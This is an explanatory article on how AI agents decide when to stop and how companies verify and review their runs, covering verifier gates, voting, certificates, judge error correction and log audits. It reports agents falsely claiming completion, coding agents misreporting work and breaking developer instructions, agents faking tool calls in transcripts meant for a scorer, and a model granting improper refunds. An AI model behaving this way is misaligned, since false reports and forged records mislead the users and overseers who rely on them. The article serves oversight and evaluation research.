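*Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) studied agents on SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which agents fix reported problems in real software. The researchers saved the code after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. In their main experiments, a median of 35–60% of the steps in successful runs came after the first correct version. Claude Haiku 5.5 (54%) and GPT-6 Luna (36%) fell in the same range.

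Agents spent most of those steps running tests and rereading code. Most runs that reached a correct version kept it to the end, but in 1–8% a later edit broke the code and the agent never repaired it. With the model Laguna-XS.2 on problems in several programming languages, the agent broke the code and then repaired it in another 31% of the runs that had reached a correct version.

The agent couldn't check its work against the hidden tests, so some of its extra steps were useful. Qwen3-Coder solved 44% of the Python problems. In the runs that reached a correct version, its first edit was already correct 82% of the time. If it had always stopped there, it would have solved only about 36% of the problems. Stopping at exactly the right point would save a third or more of the work, but a cruder rule would lose some successes.

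### Agents that end too soon

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 46 long command-line tasks, usually with a 90-minute limit. The grader awards partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 660 unresolved runs, 518 ran out of time and 124 ended because the agent chose to stop.

The researchers classify 14 of the 124 voluntary exits as false finishes, meaning that the agent stopped with a score of at least 0.75 and time left. Kimi K2.7 Code, for example, stopped at 0.92 on a database task. On another task, seven models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. That task may have had a requirement that was easy to miss, and if so, a verifier built on a different model might have missed it too.

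The remaining 110 exits are harder to interpret. Kimi K2.6 stopped with an average score of 0.11, and an agent that stops so early may have given up rather than mistaken its work for finished. The 124 exits exclude runs that ended voluntarily and succeeded, so they don't show how often a decision to stop was wrong.

#### Working until the count is right

Some goals require a set number of items, such as entering all 100 invoices in a folder. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu et al., 2026) uses the term "quantitative goal persistence" for continuing until a verifier has confirmed the required number of distinct, valid items. Claiming to be done before then is a false completion. Stopping before then without claiming completion, or turning to the user instead of continuing, is a premature stop.

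In one test, agents had to find up to 100 matching items in software projects. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 solved many of the tasks that asked for 50 items, but only 3 of 9 in each condition that asked for 100. Adding a checklist to the prompt didn't help.

The researchers also ran simpler agents under three kinds of control. The standard version let the agent decide when to stop. A gated version did not let the run end until the count was right. A third version also tracked progress so that the agent didn't repeat work.

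| Task and model | Standard | Gated | Gated, with progress tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding items, GPT-4.1 mini | 3% | 8% | 72% |
| Finding items, GPT-5.4 | 31% | 47% | 69% |
| Small data jobs, GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Small data jobs, GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The gate kept agents from stopping early, which raised GPT-5.4's success at finding items but barely helped GPT-4.1 mini. Neither model finished any of the small data jobs. Under the gate, 87% of the items that GPT-4.1 mini submitted in the search tasks were duplicates. Progress tracking helped much more, though some of that gain came from the control software doing part of the work, such as moving the agent to the next page of search results.

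### Refusing to end without a verifier's agreement

*VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) applies a gate to desktop work, where success is harder to define than a count. The agent turns the task into conditions that should be visible on the screen and checks them against the evidence at each step. When it judges that all of them hold, a separate call to the same model rereads the original instruction and looks for direct visual evidence that the task is complete. The run ends only if both agree. After a rejection, the agent receives feedback on which evidence is missing.

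In one task, the user wanted the slide numbers in a presentation changed to red. The agent changed one master slide, a template that controls how other slides look, and claimed to be done. The judge rejected the claim because the number was still grey and the file unsaved. The agent looked up instructions, found a second master slide, changed both and tried again. The judge accepted the colour but rejected the claim because the agent still hadn't saved the file. The agent then saved it, and the judge accepted the third attempt. Resubmission worked because the agent fixed something each time.

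The average effect was smaller than this case suggests. The table includes *CANDID*'s results, and all the tests used the same 361 OSWorld tasks.

| Agent and check | Step limit | Success without check | Success with check | False completions without check | False completions with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, *VLAA-GUI* | 100 | 68.8% | 71.7% | 105 | 91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, *VLAA-GUI* | 100 | 67.3% | 68.8% | 102 | 100 |
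| Gemini 3 Flash, *VLAA-GUI* | 50 | 66.0% | 63.1% | Not reported | Not reported |
| OpenCUA-7B, *CANDID* | 100 | 26.1% | 30.6% | 241 | 172 |

Even with the check, Sonnet 4.6 ended 92% of its failed tasks with a false claim of completion. Its judge was the same model with much the same evidence, so it probably made many of the same mistakes.

#### Requiring a unanimous vote

*CANDID* is designed for small models that run on a company's own machines. When the model proposes to stop, the system asks it four more times what to do next. The run ends only if every valid answer is to stop. Otherwise, the system discards the votes to stop and carries out one of the other suggestions.

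A majority vote was too weak a check because OpenCUA-7B so often favored stopping. The vote overturned only 5.5% of the proposals to stop and reduced false completions only from 241 to 232, whereas the unanimous rule overturned about half of the proposals.

Requiring a unanimous vote was less effective on the larger Qwen3-VL-30B. In 101 of the 137 failed tasks where the model proposed to stop, the proposal still passed the vote. If each extra answer were an independent draw with the same error rate, that rate would have to be about 93%. More likely, some screens mislead the model almost every time, so asking again helps little.

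For comparison, the researchers tested a verifier with strict written instructions instead of a vote. It passed 95 of 112 failed tasks.

#### Auditing the claim against the work

*StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's claim that it is done as a proposal to be checked. The system keeps a list of requirements, each marked pending, verified or invalidated, and only a verifier can change the marks. The verifier can inspect files, spreadsheet cells and application settings as well as the screen.

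One task was to fill in 21 spreadsheet cells with the host cities of three conferences for each year from 2013 to 2019. The agent claimed to be done after filling 8. An audit rejected the claim, and the agent continued until all 21 had a city. The system without the audit left many cells blank and put a search query in one before it ran out of steps. Counting filled cells can show that a table is unfinished, but not that a city is wrong.

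Wu and colleagues also tested the final check on 354 recorded runs. It recognised 81% of the successful runs and had an F1 of 0.76, compared with 67% and 0.70 for a verifier that saw only screenshots. These figures imply that the check's precision was about 0.72, so more than a quarter of the runs it accepted had failed. If 62% of the runs were successful, as in the main test of the same model, a check that accepted every run would have an F1 of 0.77. The final check therefore helped mainly by rejecting fewer successful runs, not by catching more false claims of success.

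#### Requiring proof for each answer

A more rigid approach works when the task is to answer questions from data. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) requires the agent to submit a certificate that links each part of its answer to a recorded tool result. A program checks that the result exists, came from a successful call, and concerns the right item and dates, then repeats any calculation. It allows the run to end only if every check passes. Because the program is deterministic, it rejects a faulty certificate however many times the agent resubmits it.

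Liu compared this program with a model that read the whole trace and with a reconstruction of an existing stopping controller. Half of the runs started with the answer ready, and half with something missing.

| Stopping check | Unfinished runs ended too early | Finished runs refused | Runs completed with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 0 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 97 of 132 |
| Existing controller | 40 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 92 of 132 |
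| Model reading the whole trace | 18 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 64 of 132 |

Compared with the existing controller, the certificate added about one decision and a quarter of a cent to each run. But the tasks were synthetic, and someone had to specify in advance which answers were required and what evidence would count. The program also relies on the tool records, so the certificate could pass if the accounting system wrongly reported a successful save, as it might in Run 4.

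#### Giving the agent a second attempt

Sumyk and Kosovan (2025), in *Are We Done Yet?*, tested whether a verifier's feedback can turn failures into successes. They wrote 1,260 tasks for 42 built-in macOS applications and ran three agents. The verifier, a model, used the task and the final screenshot to judge whether the task was complete, and explained its verdict. If it judged the task incomplete, the agent received the explanation and tried once more from where it had stopped.

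The best combination of judge and agent reached 73% accuracy, while the weakest reached 52%, barely above chance. Feedback still raised the agents' success rates by an average of 27% in relative terms, which would take an agent from a 40% success rate to about 51%.

Some of this gain may have come from the second attempt itself, since the comparison agents had only one. The judges were models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A current model would probably judge more accurately, but a single final screenshot still wouldn't show that a change was unsaved.

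### What a strict check costs

When a check rejects a finished run, the agent goes back to work on it. With a false negative rate of 0.31, an agent that re-entered every rejected invoice would create 31 duplicates for every 100 it had entered correctly. The feedback should name the missing evidence and direct the agent to look for it before redoing any work, for example by searching the ledger for the invoice number. Sumyk and Kosovan report only the net change in success, so their results don't show how often a second attempt damaged a task the agent had already completed.

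An agent can also run out of steps after its claims of completion are rejected. With *CANDID*'s unanimous vote, OpenCUA-7B made about 70 fewer false completions, but only about 16 more tasks succeeded, and the number of runs that hit the step limit rose from 19 to 65. This is still an improvement for a company, because a run that hits the limit is easier to recognize as unfinished than one the agent falsely reports as complete. Checking uses steps, which may also explain why Gemini 3 Flash did worse with *VLAA-GUI*'s gate at a 50-step limit but better at 100.

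More intervention can lower an agent's success rate. When *CANDID* had Qwen3-VL-30B choose among several suggestions at every step, the model's false completions fell from 97 to 44, but it hit the step limit in 239 tasks instead of 135, and its success rate dropped from 35% to 23%.

An agent that can't satisfy the verifier may repeat the same action. Han and colleagues added a rule that when the agent has twice taken an action that changed nothing, it must switch method, for example from clicking to a keyboard shortcut. If the same screen appears three times, the agent must change its whole strategy. Together with a model that watches for longer patterns, these rules cut the share of steps that Gemini 3 Flash spent in loops from 4.9% to 2.8%. The rules could do harm when a task requires repetition, such as entering ten similar invoices. In *CANDID*, a loop detector lost nearly all of its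 benefit when it reacted to the second similar action instead of the third.

A company can limit these costs by capping the number of submissions. After two or three rejections, or when the verifier abstains, the run should go to a person.

### When the task cannot be done

Sometimes the agent can't reach the goal. For example, the invoice may have no due date, or the supplier may not exist in the accounting system. The agent should then stop and report the failure accurately.

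Reporting the problem is a third option in the stopping rule. Suppose a clerk can then finish the job for $10. If the agent knows that the invoice isn't saved, another $1 step is worth taking only if it has more than a 10% chance of success. If the agent is unsure, and *p* is the probability that the invoice is saved, claiming completion has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × $100, so handing the job over is cheaper unless *p* is above 0.9.

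A gate that accepts only success prevents an agent from ending this way. The one in *Push Your Agent* also blocks the agent from stopping to ask the user. That was reasonable for tasks the researchers knew were possible, but an agent that couldn't find a purchase order would have to keep going until its budget ran out. VIGIL does let an agent report failure, but even an accurate report earns no credit under B, which requires the agent to have reached the goal. Training an agent on such a score would give it no incentive to report failure.

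If an agent can easily end a run by reporting failure, it may give up on work it could finish. Liu included 36 cases in which an agent was repeating a call although another way forward was available. The existing controller's core critic, which used fixed rules, declared the agent stuck in all 36. Han and colleagues warn that repetition alone doesn't prove a task impossible, and they require separate evidence before a run can end in failure. StructAgent gives the agent separate signals for reporting that a task is impossible and for claiming that it is complete. Before accepting a report that a purchase order is missing, a verifier could require the agent to show that it had searched by both supplier and order number.

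## Reviewing finished runs after deployment

A check during a run can send the agent back to work, but a review starts after the run has ended, when a supplier may already be waiting for payment. However, a reviewer can judge a whole month of runs together. A review aims to find bad runs, estimate how many there are, and show that the agents followed the company's controls. Reviewers can concentrate on suspicious runs when looking for bad ones, but they need a random sample to estimate the total. Evidence that the agents followed the controls has to come from the record of each run, because a correct invoice doesn't show how the agent produced it.

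### How companies audited software robots

Wornow and colleagues describe a company that provides a human baseline for reviewing finished runs. After a year of development, five employees using a software robot could process invoices that had previously required 20 people. The robot was 60% accurate at first and reached 95% after six months of adjustments. A wrongly processed invoice could cost tens of thousands of dollars, so two full-time employees monitored the robot, fixed problems, added new input formats and inspected its output. An outside firm also reviewed batches by hand.

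The 95% is the robot's accuracy, and there is no figure for how many of its errors the reviewers caught. At that accuracy, 50 of 1,000 invoices would be wrong. If each error cost $10,000, the total would be $500,000, which explains why the company paid for two layers of review. A hospital in the same study paid its vendor to oversee a billing robot, but the hospital's managers still had to check the output for compliance.

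Wornow and colleagues propose three tiers of monitoring for language-model agents. First, the model validates its own runs, and repeated questions or confidence scores are used to select cases for a person to review. Second, programmed rules detect anomalies, such as a run that took an unusual amount of time. Third, people do limited checks of the kind companies already use on human work, such as random spot checks and screenshots of confirmation screens.

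The researchers didn't test the three tiers together, but the invoice runs suggest what each could catch. Run 2 (never saved) and Run 3 (skipped the purchase order) might look unusually short. Run 4, where the save failed silently, would take about as long as a good run. The lack of a confirmation message in its screenshots would reveal the failure only if the program shows that message after every successful save.

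### What a batch of verdicts means

Suppose a company reviews 1,000 runs with a judge that has a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.08 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.31, the Universal Verifier's error rates on its external test set. How useful the judge's verdicts are depends on how good the agent is.

| Runs actually complete | Accepted | Accepted wrongly | Rejected | Rejected wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
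| 500 of 1,000 | 385 | 40 (10%) | 615 | 155 (25%) |
| 900 of 1,000 | 629 | 8 (1%) | 371 | 279 (75%) |

With the weaker agent, one acceptance in ten is wrong and most rejections are right. With the better agent, nearly all acceptances are right, but three-quarters of rejections are wrong. That share would rise to about 86% if the agent matched the robot's 95%.

Re-entering every rejected invoice would therefore create 279 duplicates in the second batch. Reviewers would also have to open four flagged runs to find one real failure, and they may start to look less carefully if most flagged runs turn out to be fine.

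### Correcting the completion rate

The share of runs that the judge accepts is a poor estimate of the share that are complete. It is 38.5% in the first batch, where the truth is 50%, and 62.9% in the second, where the truth is 90%. If the error rates are known, simple algebra removes the bias. Let *p* be the true completion rate and *q* the accepted share. The judge accepts most of the complete runs and a few of the others, so

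*q* = *p*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*)FPR

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

For the second batch, this is (0.629 − 0.08) / 0.61 = 0.90. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states the correction's basic condition, that the judge must do better than guessing. If a judge accepts complete and incomplete runs at the same rate, the denominator is zero and the judge's verdicts carry no information about *p*.

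#### When the correction fails

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is for a weak judge. With the rates above, an error of one percentage point in the accepted share moves the corrected rate by 1.6 points. WebVoyager's judge, using GPT-4o, had an FPR of 0.60 and an FNR of 0.12 on the same external runs. Its denominator is 0.28, so the same error would move the corrected rate by 3.6 points.

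Error rates can also differ between workflows. Suppose the judge rejects 12% of complete invoice runs and 50% of complete contract runs, and the company measured its average FNR of 0.31 on equal numbers of each. The next batch is 80% invoices, and 80% of each kind of run is complete. With an FPR of 0.08 for both kinds, the judge accepts 65.9% of the batch, and the formula gives a completion rate of 95%. This estimate is 15 percentage points too high only because the mix of work changed. Using a separate error rate for each workflow would prevent this.

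Drift over time has the same effect. The correction works for a new agent only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on that agent's runs, an assumption that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls judge invariance. A failure of this assumption can be obvious, as with GPT-5's runs on WebVoyager, where the corrected rate would be an impossible 103%, but a wrong rate of 95% would look plausible.

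A judge that rarely flags anything may be missing defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that judges of customer transactions in a live service recognised only about a fifth of known defect patterns. If a judge caught a fifth of defective cases, raised no false alarms and flagged 10% of all cases, the true defect rate would be about 50%. The paper offers this as an illustration, because recognising a fifth of the patterns doesn't necessarily mean catching a fifth of the defective cases. It concludes more firmly that a flag rate of zero puts no upper limit on the number of defects unless people have independently labelled some cases.

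#### How many labels it takes

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the error rates from human-labelled runs and publishing a confidence interval with the corrected rate. The interval can be wide. If a company measures the error rates on 100 labelled runs, 50 of them complete, an FNR of 0.31 has a 95% margin of about 13 points either way. In the batch where 90% of runs are complete, that uncertainty alone gives the corrected rate a margin of nearly 20 points, however many runs the judge reads.

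The company would do better to have people label 100 runs picked at random from the batch, without using a judge. If the completion rate were 90%, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points.

The judge can still refine that estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and adjusts for how the sample differs from the batch:

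estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's accepted share in the batch − its accepted share in the sample)

The weight λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose people find 88 of the 100 sampled runs complete, while the judge accepted 60 of the same 100 and 62.9% of the whole batch. The sample was then probably slightly worse than the batch as a whole. With this judge, λ would be about 0.24, which raises the estimate from 88% to 88.7%. The 1,000 verdicts add little here, but the method doesn't depend on error rates measured on last year's runs.

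### Choosing which runs to check

Reviewing only the flagged runs would find 92 of the 100 failures in the second batch. The other eight are among the 629 accepted runs, so finding them requires reviewing accepted runs too. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) likewise advise people who validate an automated reviewer to sample the cases it didn't flag. Their guide, written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several other organisations, is mainly about testing AI systems, but much of its advice also applies to office work.

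Suppose the company checks all 371 rejected runs and a random 100 of the 629 accepted ones, and finds 92 failures among the rejected runs and one in the sample. The sample implies about 6 failures among all the accepted runs, so the total is about 98 and the estimated completion rate is 90.2%. Given the uncertainty about the accepted runs, the true rate is between about 87% and 91%. This calculation needs no assumption about the judge's FPR or FNR, because people have checked runs from both groups.

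A sample with no errors gives limited reassurance. With eight failures among the 629 accepted runs, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about a quarter of the time. Finding no errors in 100 runs is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, or about 19 of the 629. If a wrong invoice costs tens of thousands of dollars, the company may want to check every large invoice and sample only the small ones. Dubois and colleagues similarly recommend sampling rare but critical cases at a higher rate. The final estimate must weight each group by its actual share of the work, or the large invoices will count for too much.

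The purpose of a review also determines which errors matter. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. Such events are rare, and a person can easily confirm each one, so the automated search should miss as few as possible even if it raises false alarms. A study of how often some behaviour leads to success has to control both misses and false alarms. A company could therefore use a very sensitive rule to find changed bank details and a random sample to estimate its completion rate.

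#### Two results for each run

Completion and conformance should have separate columns in the results, because a single pass rate can hide a change in the type of failure. Suppose 90% of runs pass both checks in March and again in April. In March, the failed runs left invoices unsaved. In April, the agent saved the invoices but never matched them to a purchase order. The March failures call for entering the missing invoices, and the April failures call for looking into possible fraud.

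Kirgis and colleagues found a similar difference between agents that handle airline customers on τ-bench. They looked at 13 tasks in which the simulated customer presses for an exception to the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same on completing tasks reliably, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Both models are old, but a company that compares current agents only on completion could miss a similar difference.

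A sample may not be enough for a critical control. If the accounting system logs each match and each save, a program can check all 1,000 runs to see whether the match came before the save ("B before E"). People can then review the requirements that need judgement and the cases where the log and the screen disagree.

#### When to label new runs

Dubois and colleagues advise validating an automated reviewer again whenever the model behind it changes, because another model may apply the same instructions differently. Changes to the agent or the software it uses can also change the reviewer's error rates. If an update to the accounting program adds a message after each successful save, a reviewer that sees only screenshots may recognise many more complete runs, in which case the old FNR will be too high.

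A company can keep a fixed set of labelled runs to test each new version of the reviewer. That set won't show how a new agent fails, so runs from each new agent also need to be labelled. Labellers should work without seeing the automated verdict and, where possible, consult the ledger as well as the recording.

### Reviewers that share the agent's blind spots

Suppose an agent's first attempts fail on 100 of 1,000 invoices. Before finishing, the agent checks its work and repairs 92 of the failures. The eight that reach the monthly review are the ones this model couldn't detect. They might be saves that failed silently, or amounts it misread on a blurred scan.

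If the reviewer is the same model with the same screenshots, it will probably accept all eight failed runs, because the agent's own check has already removed the failures that the reviewer is good at catching. Its false positive rate on these runs would be close to 100%, even though it was 8% in a test with a normal mixture of failures.

Running the review again would help little, because the misread digit would mislead the reviewer again and the same eight invoices would pass. The two reviews would agree almost perfectly, and a manager could mistake that agreement for evidence that both were right.

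A different model may read the blurred digit correctly. Dubois and colleagues suggest comparing several models and sending their disagreements to a person, but warn that a model's bias towards its own work can extend to similar models' work. Detecting a silent failure still requires new evidence, such as a query to the ledger or the supplier's monthly statement.

### Do a reviewer's reasons correct people or sway them?

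A company may give its human reviewers the automated verdict to save time. Rosset and colleagues measured how this affects reviewers' judgments. The annotators of their external test set first judged each run without the Universal Verifier's verdict, then saw its verdict and scores and said whether they agreed. The annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly all from success to failure.

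| | Before seeing the verdict | After seeing the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's agreement with the annotators (κ) | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Verifier's false negative rate | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Verifier's false positive rate | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Agreement between two annotators | 79.6% | 82.5% |
| Agreement between two annotators (κ) | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Rosset and colleagues interpret the changes as failures that the annotators had missed. That is plausible, because people can easily overlook an invented price or a skipped requirement in a long recording, then easily confirm it once someone points it out. A verifier that checks every screenshot should catch more of these failures than a tired person.

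Even after seeing the verifier's verdicts, the annotators stood by many of the successes it had rejected, which is why its false negative rate remained at 0.35. Their agreement with each other rose by only three points, and κ fell slightly. If they had all deferred to the verifier, any two of them would have agreed on nearly every run.

Some annotators probably still deferred to the verdict, because the second stage asked whether they agreed with it instead of asking them to judge the run again. The study had no independent record of what was true, and no group of annotators saw a wrong verdict with a convincing explanation, so the results can't show how many of the changed judgments were corrections. Including some deliberately wrong verdicts in the second stage would help, since annotators who checked the reasoning would reject most of them.

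The answer affects any estimate that relies on these labels. Suppose a company's judge accepts 25% of a batch. The corrected completion rate is 28% with the error rates used above (0.08 and 0.31), which rest on labels given after the verdict, and 61% with the rates from the blind labels (0.05 and 0.62). A company should at least record each person's blind judgment before showing them the automated one, and settle disputed runs by inspecting the system.

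### Records that a reviewer can follow

Even a complete log can be hard to use. A reviewer checking the claim "invoice matched and saved" may have to search hundreds of entries for the match and the save. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that links an agent's claims to the evidence for them.

LEDGER runs alongside the agent and copies the record of its session. A program sorts the copy into messages, tool calls, results and other events, each with a link to the original. A model then groups these events into pieces of work, such as a command together with its output, and groups those into phases, such as inspecting, executing or validating. It also draws labelled links between them; for example, a command "produces" a file, a later test "checks" that file, and the test result "supports" a claim in the final report.

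A reviewer can start at a claim and follow its links back to the agent's actions. For Run 3, the reviewer should find no action behind the claim that the agent matched the purchase order. For Run 4, the reviewer would find a click behind the claim that the agent saved the invoice, but no later check of the ledger.

In one of the paper's two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. The first version of the function passed a test. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing points in a network, added a safeguard and ran a second test. In its closing report, the agent mentioned one passing run, but the graph showed which test covered which behaviour.

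The copied records are reliable for what they cover, but the links are a model's interpretation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the links can be incomplete or wrong, so a claim may lack a supporting link because the tool made a mistake. They keep the original records visible for this reason. They haven't measured how accurate the links are or whether the links help reviewers find more errors.

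Shortening a log can remove details an auditor needs. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) tests condensed records that a reviewer can reuse to check a run against many policies. An identifier, such as an account number, is useful only if it stays next to the action it belongs to. Three kinds of condensed record kept 30%, 57% and 71% of identifiers next to their actions. With the weakest, a reviewer might read that the agent had saved an invoice but not which one. Giving the reviewer the full action log alongside the best condensed record improved results on computer-use runs. On another set of tests, adding the full log made no difference or made results worse, so it is sensible for reviewers to read the condensed record first and keep the full log for checking.

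The log should also include what the agent was told. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer can't decide whether an agent cheated without the full instructions it received. For an office workflow, that means storing the version of the SOP in force on the day of the run, along with the versions of the model and the accounting program. Otherwise a run that correctly followed the March procedure could look like a violation when reviewed in June, after the procedure had changed.

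The agent must not be able to change the record of its run. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident in which agents faked tool calls in transcripts they expected a scorer to read. The software that carries out the agent's actions should write the log, and the agent's account should have no permission to edit or delete it. A log stored on the agent's machine offers little protection if the agent fully controls that machine.

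### What reviews of real logs have found

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies of deployed agents, examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. Some developers worked with an agent inside a code editor, and others gave it commands in a terminal. The researchers looked for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done.

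GPT-5.4 read each session and proposed 29,896 episodes. A second pass by the same model checked whether the conversation supported each one, and kept 16,118, or 53.9%. The first pass had typically erred by flagging behaviour as improper although the developer hadn't complained, or by attributing problems to agents when the log lacked the files or tool calls needed to judge them. Two experts then reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and confirmed 93%.

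The second pass was therefore useful even though it used the same model. It had the narrower task of testing a stated claim against quoted evidence. It could remove false alarms but couldn't find an episode the first pass had missed.

In 22.6% of the confirmed episodes, the agent misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. In 38.3%, it broke an explicit instruction from the developer, and this share was higher in terminal sessions (49.5%) than in editors (32.3%). Some episodes involved both. Problems became less frequent per message between February 2025 and April 2026, but false reports and broken instructions made up a growing share of them.

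In nine of ten episodes, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort or lost trust. Only 9% of episodes had a visible resolution, and in 91% of those the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. Agents corrected themselves without prompting in 3%. The mild consequences therefore don't show that the agents were safe to leave alone, because nobody is watching to object when, for example, an agent enters invoices overnight.

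These percentages are shares of known problems, so they don't give the chance that a particular session will go wrong. The study counts only problems that developers noticed and mentioned, which would exclude most silent failures. The developers had chosen to make their logs public, so they may not be typical.

After a session with a problem, the next session in the same project also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. This may be because some projects are harder than others, but a reviewer who finds a problem in one run would still have good reason to check the runs just before and after it.

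Reviewing logs can also reveal that the standard is wrong. Kirgis and colleagues studied 13 agents on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those where the more capable agents did relatively worse. Models, and then people, investigated why. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

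Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents completed reliably over five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that agents almost never completed the faulty tasks reliably, so results on half of the benchmark reflected errors in the tasks themselves. Because the search for faulty tasks started from failures, it is less informative about tasks that agents could pass too easily.

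The runs came from a benchmark, but the method would work equally well in an accounts department. If every agent and most clerks fail the conformance check on one supplier's invoices, the reviewer should find out whether the SOP is out of date before blaming the agents.
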